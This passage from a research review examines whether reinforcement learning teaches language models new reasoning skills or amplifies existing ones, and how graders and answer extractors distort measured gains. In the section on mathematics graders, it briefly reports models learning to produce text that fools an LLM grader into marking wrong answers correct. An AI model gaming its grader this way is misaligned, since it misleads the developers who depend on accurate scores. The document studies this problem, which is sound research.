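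*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector computed from a base model's internal states. Applying it made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, meaning abandon a line of work and try another, but did not make the base model do so. The base model therefore had a direction that training could use but lacked at least part of the behaviour. So finding a related internal pattern in a base model is weaker evidence of a latent capability than getting the base model to use that pattern.

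### Reading internal states

Internal states can also help explain why a model failed, which a score alone does not show. If a base model answers 23 + 34 incorrectly, it may never have computed 57, or it may have computed 57 but failed to write it. A researcher can look for the sum with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from the internal state. Harding and Sharadin expected that behaviour alone would sometimes not be enough to answer such questions.

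A probe can also do some of the computation itself. If the model's internal state stores 23 and 34 separately, a probe that takes weighted sums could learn to add them, and the researcher would wrongly credit the model with the addition. One check is to alter the part of the state that the probe reads and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, combines probes with such interventions to investigate whether a model already has internal signals of its uncertainty that training connects to its reports and decisions. In one task, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers when it answers the question separately. In the other, the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question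 or pass it on. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes the game as a way to discourage models from judging difficulty by surface cues.

The study predicted that the model's self-evaluation would track its uncertainty before any training for these tasks, and that training on one task would help on the other. It also predicted that, after training, a linear probe would find the uncertainty signal more easily in the states from which the model reports its confidence, and that changing the relevant directions in those states would change the reports.

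The findings supported all four. The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and the match improved after instruction tuning and again after further fine-tuning. Training on the Delegate Game improved the confidence reports, although the training labels specified only whether to answer or delegate. The interventions changed the model's reported confidence but largely preserved its accuracy. This suggests they changed how the model evaluated its answers without much affecting how it found them, a difference that can't be seen from an accuracy score alone.

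This evidence suggests that training strengthened a signal the model already had and led the model to use it more. But the transfer between tasks may not be general. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training a model to state its confidence on single questions did not carry over to choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

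Evidence from a model's internal states also needs a criterion of success. The criterion here was the model's own uncertainty, while other researchers use correctness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy before training (r = 0.04). The correlation was 0.73 after training, but the researchers then measured confidence with a probe instead of asking for it, so part of the rise may come from the change of method.

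Suppose a model always drops the carry and answers 27 + 34 with 51, giving that answer nearly all its probability. If it reports high confidence, the report matches its low internal uncertainty but not its accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models' reports generally match their internal uncertainty better than their accuracy. Researchers looking at the same internal states could therefore disagree about whether a model knows its limits, depending on whether they compare its reports with its own uncertainty or with the truth.

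## Training experiments on new combinations of skills and on transfer

Most of the base models discussed so far learned from text that outsiders can't fully inspect. If such a model solves a seemingly unfamiliar kind of problem after reinforcement learning, its pretraining text may still have included similar problems. To avoid this uncertainty, some researchers invent skills that appear in no pretraining text, teach them to a model one at a time, and then check what reinforcement learning adds. Others pretrain small models from scratch on data they generated themselves.

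### Combining functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. One, func_16, removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the definitions and worked out the output for many strings. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 resulting examples. The model could then apply func_16 from its name alone.

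The second stage used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outputs on problems showing only the functions' names. Some runs included nested problems such as func_2(func_16(x)). The researchers trained on one set of functions and tested on combinations of functions from another set, which the model had learned only individually. They also tried rejection fine-tuning, which samples the model's own answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to reproduce them.

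| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of nested functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. Before this training, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for example by working out only one function. Afterwards none did, and the most common failure was a mistake inside a single function.

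How new this skill is depends partly on what the first stage did to the model. Llama had surely read nested function calls in computer code. The first stage then trained it on 116,000 examples with one function each, which may have taught it to work out one function and stop. Reinforcement learning on pairs could have undone that habit, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because rejection fine-tuning on pairs should have undone it too, yet it left the model at 15%.

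Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found on mathematics benchmarks. On problems with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues call this clear evidence of a new skill, and suggest that earlier studies missed such skills because they trained and tested on problems that base models could already solve.

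A lead that grows with more attempts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap between any two models grows at first if both rarely succeed. If one model solves a problem in 4% of attempts and another in 0.1%, the gap in pass@k is 3.9 points at one attempt, 89 points at 100 and 36 points at 1,024. The starting model's failure to catch up after 1,024 attempts is more useful evidence.

### How the success of single steps adds up

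Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in algebraic systems they had invented, yet the models improved on longer problems. One operation adds letters by their positions in the alphabet, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. A starting model failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. The one-in-eight threshold is sensible because the unchanged model would seldom succeed that often if it were sampled again.

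By their formula, N independent steps with success rate p succeed together with probability p^N, which for ten steps is 2.8% at 70% each and 60% at 95% each. The length of the problem then decides whether such an improvement looks like a new ability:

| Steps | Success at 70% per step | Success at 95% per step | Chance of at least one success in 128 attempts at 70% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | nearly 100% |
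| 10 | 2.8% | 60% | 97% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 36% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.000002% | 7.7% | 0.0002% |

At ten steps, repeated sampling would show that the untrained model could already solve the problem, and most people would call the training sharpening. At fifty steps, the untrained model would essentially never succeed, and they would call the same training creation. Wang and colleagues describe it as amplification at the level of steps that must appear as creation at the level of whole problems. That is correct but incomplete. Training raises per-step accuracy from 70% to 95% in every row, so whether the capability counts as "new" depends on the problem length and the sampling budget as much as on the training.

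The measurements fit the formula fairly well. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps correlated with its success on whole problems, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, Llama and Gemma models were much better at operations they had done poorly on, but noticeably worse at some they had already handled well.

The formula greatly overestimates accuracy on combinations of the string functions. After reinforcement learning on single functions, Yuan and colleagues' model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. Multiplication therefore predicts 81% accuracy for two functions and 73% for three. The model scored below 25% on two and near zero on three, so it lacked something besides the ability to apply each function reliably.

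A likely reason for the difference is that a written sum of several terms prompts a model to work through it one operation at a time, as in school arithmetic. Nested functions with unfamiliar names are less likely to prompt this, especially if the model has just been trained to stop after one function.

### When separate practice is not enough

Other experiments mostly support Yuan and colleagues' view that models need to practise combinations. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used tasks about data structures, the forms in which programs store information. In a single-step task, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A composed task might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers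 trained one copy of each of several models on single-step tasks and another on composed tasks, for the same number of training steps.

Training on sequences of steps improved the models' accuracy on sequences and largely preserved or improved their accuracy on single steps. Training on single steps did not reliably improve accuracy on sequences. It helped a little when a sequence repeated one operation, and hardly at all when insertions and deletions alternated. The two kinds of training differed most on a task that involves building results in separate branches and then merging them. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at the single steps of that task, but as problems got longer, the version trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero accuracy on the whole task.

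He and colleagues attribute this to errors that grow over a sequence and to the model having to work on lists it has produced itself, which practice on single steps may not cover. Their comparison gives sequences some advantage, though, because with the number of training steps held equal, a model that practises sequences performs more operations in total. That extra practice can't explain the result on the branching task, where the single steps were already easy.

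*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. Reinforcement learning often brought models above 69% on separate skills, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem needed two skills together. The exceptions involved closely related skills.

The structure of a combination also affects how well models learn it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, lopsided ones. They stayed weak on expressions that keep branching to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). Both examples contain three operations, so a formula that only counts steps would give the same result for both.

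### Models pretrained on known data

In all these experiments, the starting model had been trained on a large part of the internet, so it was unclear which skills it already had. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty by pretraining models of 100 million parameters on generated word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. A program compared each solution with the correct chain of steps and counted it only if every step and the final answer were right.

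Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems of the lengths seen in pretraining but left pass@128 unchanged, as in many studies of released models. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were harder, but the base model solved some of them within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on these harder problems raised pass@128 at that length and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. There were no gains when the problems were already familiar or were too far beyond the model's range.

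These results support the view that the choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement over pass@k. They also fit the idea of accessible support. The model needed to train on problems it could occasionally solve, but what it learned carried over to problems it had almost never solved.

Another experiment varied how much the model saw of one setting for word problems during pretraining. The pretraining data included problems of up to 20 operations in a first setting, but only two-operation problems in a second. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the relevant pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the longer reasoning to it. With 1%, the model could learn to solve even 20-operation problems there. The exact threshold probably means little for a model trained on the web, since these small models were trained only on generated arithmetic. But the result is good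 evidence that reinforcement learning needs some relevant pretraining data, and that a small amount can be enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested mid-training, the late stage of pretraining in which Olmo had learned some of its reasoning. They used ordinary next-token prediction on problems of 11 to 14 operations. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

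### New procedures or a choice among old ones

A higher score on long problems doesn't show whether the model is using a new method or using an old one more reliably. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which a program can classify every step. The task's artificial grammar lets a model replace certain strings with single letters, such as "dff" with "b". They pretrained a model on chains of these single replacements, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to one target letter.

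The model's answer was limited to 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary chain of replacements on the harder problems. Each of the five difficulty levels had 16 test problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 problems at the easiest level, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved hard problems reliably within 16 attempts.

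The model did so by taking valid shortcuts that combine replacements into one step. If the grammar allows "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in a single step. The pretraining data contained no such combined steps. The model began to use them more often after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about 12,500 they were more common than ordinary replacements. It reused many of the same shortcuts on later problems, so it was not just finding one by luck each time.

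The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an invalid shortcut could also earn it. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, while reinforcement learning kept them rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by the way GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and some feature appears in k⁺ of the successful attempts and k⁻ of the failed ones. Writing out the GRPO advantages shows that the pressure on the feature is proportional to

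k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If an invalid step appears in one of four successful attempts and six of twelve failed ones, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4, so training on both makes the step rarer. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the successes, so it would train the model to copy the invalid step from the one attempt that succeeded despite it.

This is the clearest evidence in this group that reinforcement learning can build a procedure the base model did not practise. But the base model's failure on the hardest problems depends on the 256-token limit. It had already learned the ordinary replacements, and with more tokens it might have solved many of those problems the long way. The limit is part of the harness, which therefore partly determined which problems counted as unsolvable and which new procedure was worth learning. The researchers report a similar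 result from training Qwen3-4B, a model pretrained on natural text, to simplify logical circuits.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies emerge when they trained models with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. The problems use the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around to 0 after 10, with invented symbols in place of the digits. Some give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the start. For instance, if adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, a model can work backward by subtracting 1 to get 2, then subtracting 3 to get 10. They taught copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason forward, backward or both ways on problems of 2 to 5 steps, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of 6 to 9 steps.

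| Strategies taught | Accuracy on 2–5 steps before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on 6–9 steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model that knew both strategies had been choosing between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to reason forward when it had the starting number and backward when it had the result. The other two models each got better at applying the one strategy it knew to longer problems, but neither discovered the other strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among strategies and improves them, and they treat combining steps as a form of improvement.

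Their runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas the shortcuts in the grammar experiment took about 5,000 rounds to become noticeable. Steps and rounds aren't directly comparable, and the models and tasks differ, but the runs could have been too short for a new strategy to emerge. The result still shows that a model can get much better without a new strategy, so a large gain alone is poor evidence that the model has found one.

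### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

If reinforcement learning teaches a model mathematics through the reward, a reward with no information about mathematics should teach it nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and measuring its score on MATH500. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and giving random rewards by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or nothing from the wrong-answer and random rewards.

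Random rewards can still change a model because GRPO, the training method, limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short program as part of its reasoning, and it is more accurate when it does, even though nothing runs the program. This habit became more common during training even with useless rewards. Models without a similarly helpful habit had less to gain.

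Karan and Du raised the same model's score on the same test by 19.4 points just by lowering the temperature, which makes the size of the effect less surprising. A training method that concentrates probability on the model's usual answers could produce much of the same gain, whatever the reward.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It completed none of the questions in a set released after the model. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Accurate rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while random and wrong rewards did not.

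Leaked problems and useful habits could both have contributed to the random-reward gain, and either way the gain came from what the model had learned earlier. This strongly supports the latent-capacity account for one model family on one familiar test. It doesn't show that correct rewards teach nothing, because improvement on the new problems depended on the accuracy of the reward. It is also a good reason to distrust claims about reinforcement learning that rest only on Qwen and public mathematics tests. Yuan and colleagues chose Llama for their string experiments partly to reduce this risk.

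Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model families may also differ because mid-training prepared Qwen for this kind of reinforcement learning. They cite work in which Llama models were given mid-training on structured reasoning and then responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models.

### Correct answers without useful reasoning

Even an accurate reward covers only part of what a model writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that rewarding correct answers also improves the reasoning before them. They used 40 kinds of puzzle and worked mainly with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

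They measured how much an answer depends on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens of reasoning and p_T the probability after all T tokens, their measure is

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. A value near zero means that the model would have given the same answer after almost any amount of reasoning.

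A second measure is whether the written reasoning is sufficient for someone else to reach the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out twice, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning passes if the two answers agree.

RLVR improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. In a task that requires several changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never showed the grid after each change. Causal importance and sufficiency both improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

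A model can have a low CIR because it finds the answer early and spends the remaining tokens checking it, so a low CIR doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning. As a better control, the researchers trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished about 5 points behind the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks it finished 18 points ahead. So on a sizeable group of tasks, training improved the model's answers while the reasoning contributed little or nothing.

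On eight tasks where the model's reasoning had been poor, the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Causal importance then rose to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65. Without those examples, both had ended below 0.1. In a separate experiment, adding either measure to the reward improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. The three-billion-parameter model could produce useful reasoning on these tasks, but rewarding only the answer did not train it to do so.

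The grammar experiment seems to show the opposite, since rewarding the final letter led to mostly valid steps. The difference in tasks probably explains this. In the grammar, the model reaches the target through the steps it writes, and it usually misses if those steps are invalid. In many of the puzzles, it can reach the answer without writing the steps down. Rewarding only answers therefore improves written reasoning to the extent that the answers depend on it.

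Zhang and colleagues found that grading the steps helped even when answers depended on them, though the benefit was smaller. Adding a reward for correct steps raised pass@1 on their hardest problems by 4 to 5 points and reduced the number of right answers reached by invalid reasoning.

### Transfer beyond the graded task

If training built only the behaviour that earns the reward, it should help little on other tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested their string-trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle not used in the reinforcement learning. All but one of the models had first been fine-tuned on the puzzle's basic arithmetic. On puzzles with three numbers, their accuracy was about 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single string functions and 35% after training that included pairs. The remaining model, which had trained on pairs of string functions but had never learned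 the Countdown basics, failed completely.

The string grader cannot reward arithmetic, so the model must have learned something more general about carrying out a task in stages. But with four numbers, its accuracy reached only about 6%, while the other models were near zero.

Yuan and colleagues use this result to interpret two other studies. Logic-RL reported gains in mathematics after training on logic puzzles, and Guru found that areas covered more heavily in pretraining benefited more from training in other areas. Both findings would make sense if reinforcement learning teaches ways of combining skills and pretraining supplies most of the skills.

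Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry those gains over to other areas. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning tended to preserve or improve its performance in other areas, while fine-tuning on worked solutions often made it worse. So the training method may matter as much as the subject. Some transfer may also come from learning an answer format, since a model that learns to finish with an answer the grader can read will score higher on many tests.

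### Whether verifiability decides what models learn

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a broader claim about graders in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. He notes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve, and proposes that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. In his account, training is easier when people agree on what counts as success, when checks are fast, have little noise and can be run in large numbers, and when solutions can be ranked by quality.

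The best argument that capability is defined by what graders can measure comes from how the training works. RLVR can't start without an automatic check, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. The controlled experiments also show that the choice of what to grade has large effects. A model learned to nest functions when it was rewarded for pairs of them, but not when it was rewarded only for single functions. Models that weren't rewarded for clear reasoning often stopped producing it. If developers mostly train on tasks that are easy to check, models will probably become dependable at those tasks sooner than at equally difficult ones that need expert judgement.

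Every task in these experiments had an exact automatic check, but the results ranged from almost no improvement to near-perfect scores. Reinforcement learning needed occasional successes to reward, and it depended on skills from earlier training. Greenblatt and colleagues found that an accurate reward largely failed to restore a hidden mathematical ability when the model almost never succeeded. This kind of training seems to require tasks whose answers can be checked, but checkability is a poor predictor of how much a model will gain.

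The effect of easy checking is also hard to separate from the effect of exposure during pretraining. Mathematics and programming are easy to check, but pretraining text also contains a great deal of both, so their rapid progress could be due as much to that text as to the graders. Models have gained other abilities without a grader, such as GPT-3's ability to translate French. A fair test of Wei's claim would compare two tasks with equal coverage in pretraining and similar difficulty for people, where only one has a quick and accurate check.

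Wei's claim is about causes, so it supports the measurement account less than it may appear to. If a grader causes a model to acquire an ability, the model must then have that ability, and other tests can detect it. In the Countdown result, for example, training with a grader for string functions changed how the model did arithmetic. Someone who defines capability by the grader would still need to explain why training for one grader raised scores under another.

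## Grading the same answers in different ways

The training experiments changed the model and its score together. A more direct test of the measurement account is to grade the same outputs again by a different rule. Because the text doesn't change, any difference between the two scores comes from the graders. If a trained model leads its base model by 30 points under one grader and by 10 under another, at least one grader mismeasures how much better the trained model's answers are.

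### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric.

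Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match grader gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Per-token accuracy rises by 15 points with each row, but the first increase adds about one point to the exact-match score and the last adds 49. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would probably score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

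When Schaeffer and colleagues regraded the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, much of the jump in scores became steady improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and an all-or-nothing mark for multiple choice. The researchers also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by grading them with similarly strict metrics.

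Later work found limits to this explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in pretraining. On some tests, models scored near chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, and this threshold remained under smoother metrics. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

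The metric can therefore explain a sharp bend in a curve, but that doesn't make the strict score wrong. Someone who needs the product of two numbers gains nothing from an answer with nine of its ten digits correct. Wang and colleagues used the same formula for problems with many steps, where a single mistake also makes the result wrong.

### Where a correct answer can lose its mark

A grader can also reject a correct answer. Most automatic graders work in stages, and a base model that correctly multiplies 19 by 3 can still be marked wrong at any stage.

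| Stage | How the model can lose the mark for 57 |
|---|---|
| Stopping | It reaches the length limit before answering, or it goes on to invent another question and the program takes the answer to that one. |
| Extraction | It writes 57 in a sentence, but the program looks only inside a box. |
| Format | It tries to write the box command but makes a typing error, so there is no box to find. |
| Equivalence | The program finds "57.0" or "fifty-seven" and does not treat it as equal to 57. |

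All four happen in practice. In the outputs that Lyu collected, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B ran to the length limit on almost every question. Another base model often left out the backslash that begins the box command. Applying one grader's clean-up rules to the answer key as well as the model's answers changed the marks of 381 free-form items, all from wrong to correct.

Graders also give marks by accident. One extractor, the part of a grader that finds the answer in the text, returns the whole response if it finds no boxed answer. Lyu's scoring program then looked at the first character, so a response that began with "Answer" counted as choosing option A. This rule gave marks to 7.0% of the base models' multiple-choice outputs and 4.6% of the RLVR models'.

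Such errors distort a comparison when they affect one model more than the other. Suppose a base model answers 40% of questions correctly and a trained model answers 50%. If the grader misses 14% of the correct answers from each, the measured scores are 34.4% and 43%, and the gain shrinks from 10 points to 8.6. If it misses 30% of the base model's correct answers and 5% of the trained model's, the measured scores are 28% and 47.5%, and the gain nearly doubles to 19.5 points.

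### How much of a gain comes from format

Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box* (October 2026) measures this distortion in released models. The main experiment used seven pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained directly from it by RLVR. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight tests, under one prompt that asked for a boxed answer and another that specified no format. Lyu then graded the outputs with nine extractors copied from six public code repositories.

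Lyu also wrote a more lenient extractor as a common standard. For multiple choice, it accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. When it finds no answer, it marks the question wrong, whichever model wrote the output. If g_public is the trained model's gain under a public extractor and g_common is its gain under the common one, the share due to format is

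(g_public − g_common) / g_public.

Lyu combines comparisons by summing their numerators and denominators separately before dividing, so a comparison with almost no gain can't dominate the result.

The main result concerns three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge. Lyu kept the 46 comparisons in which a public extractor measured a clear gain and the common extractor could read both models' answers about equally often. They came from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The average gain was 22.5 points under the public extractors and 4.0 under the common one, which gives the 82% format share (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%). Including every readable comparison with a gain or loss of any size lowers the share to 75%.

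The cause is that the base models boxed their answers less often than the RLVR models. Among outputs in which the common extractor found an answer, 27% of those from base models contained a box, compared with 58% of those from RLVR models. On the mathematics tests MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed at least 96% of their answers, and extractors that read only boxes measured almost the same gain as the common one.

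The result could have come from the common extractor itself, which Lyu wrote. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answers or which model had written each response, and a third settled disagreements. The format share based on their readings was 77%. The test of whether they agreed with the extractor was inconclusive by the criteria Lyu had set in advance, and no person has read the responses. But 77% and 82% support the same broad conclusion about these pairs.

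In one case, even the common extractor seems to have overstated the gain. On ARC-Challenge, it had reduced Qwen2.5-7B's measured improvement from 30.6 points to 9.8, but it found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. An extractor from the developers of Qwen2.5-Math, which also looks for letters in ordinary text, found the correct letter in 43 of those 56 and measured a gain of 1.0 point. On a sample of 80 questions, the language-model readers scored both models at 90%.

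The main result also depends on which public extractor is used. The format share was 85% and 83% with the two extractors that read only boxes, but 56% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. The group that trained all four RLVR models based its own evaluation of the SimpleRL-Zoo models on the Qwen2.5-Math code, so the gains it published for those models may include less format gain than Lyu's main figure suggests.

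The effect also did not appear in the larger pair that Lyu could analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a method called DAPO. Its format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. When asked for a box, the base model already wrote one in 99% of its outputs, so training could barely increase that rate. Lyu had said beforehand that a share below 40% would restrict the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The larger pair also differs from the smaller models in training method and developer, so size may not be the reason.

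No extractor is neutral for every model. In a 100-question trial comparing a Llama-3.1-8B model before and after training, the common extractor measured a 19-point loss in accuracy, while two others measured no change and a 5-point gain. Training had moved the model's answers away from the places the common extractor searches. Among the answers it could extract, accuracy was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after, so the apparent loss came mostly from answers the common extractor missed.

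### Strict and lenient scores during training

Released models show only the start and end of training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained their own models, followed them through training, and graded every output in two ways. The strict grade counted an answer only if it was correct and inside the box or answer tags required for the reward. The lenient grade accepted a correct answer anywhere the program could find it, if necessary by taking the last number in the text.

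They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions. A short training run on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on that test by 23 points and lenient accuracy by 5. It also raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3. In one example, the starting model correctly got 7 but left out the tags, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

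Only tagged or boxed answers could earn reward, so the rise in strict accuracy isn't surprising in itself. The useful finding is that, in the main experiment, strict accuracy was roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of outputs with a valid wrapper. If a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time but wraps only 10% of its answers, its strict score will be about 3%. Wrapping every answer would raise that to 30% with no improvement in arithmetic.

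The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This is a small network that represents each internal state as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned list. They trained one on states from 13 points in the training run and held it fixed, so that each pattern meant the same thing throughout. The patterns that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, new steps and the edges of mathematical text, while patterns for the objects and units in a problem weakened.

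Adding the strengthened patterns to the starting model's internal state, without training it, raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Lenient accuracy was 27.5% for the starting model, 33.3% with the added patterns and 30.8% after training, with intervals about 16 points wide. The experiment therefore reproduced the change in format well, but it gives little evidence about whether reasoning improved.

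Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, strict accuracy was 40.8%, up from 5.0% for the starting model, and 98% of outputs had a valid wrapper. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Accuracy therefore improved about eightfold under strict grading, but only by about a third under lenient grading. About 86% of the strengthening of internal patterns happened in the first 50 steps of the original run, and Du and colleagues conclude that the model learned the format quickly and improved its reasoning more slowly. The lenient gain comes from one run with a small model, but it suggests that format doesn't explain all of the improvement.

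They also found a group of patterns that mattered for arithmetic. Removing these from a trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of format patterns changed it by less than 1 point. Adding the arithmetic patterns to the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained from training. A fixed addition to the model's internal state could supply the format, but not most of the calculation.

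### Error rates of mathematics graders

Mathematics answers are harder to check against a reference answer than multiple-choice ones, because the same quantity can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or a longer expression. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based graders almost never accepted a wrong answer but recognised only about 86% of the correct ones on average. These graders missed more correct answers as the models they graded became stronger.

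A language model used as a grader can recognise more equivalent forms of an answer. Huang and colleagues found that such graders were more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool. When these graders supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, the model being trained could find patterns of text that were marked correct without giving a correct answer. A grader with a low error rate on a fixed set of answers therefore won't necessarily have a low error rate on answers from a model trained against it.

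You can't predict from a grader's strictness alone whether it will favour the base model or the trained one. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found that two extractors that take the last number in a response measured RLVR gains about a quarter smaller than the common extractor did. On the multiple-choice tests, the box-only extractors had exaggerated the gain.

### Base models that score too low

Even with a perfect grader, the measured gain is misleading if the tester runs the base model badly. In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this complaint about seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning. The seven included the work on spurious rewards, the work on training with a single example, and three papers on rewarding models for their own confidence.

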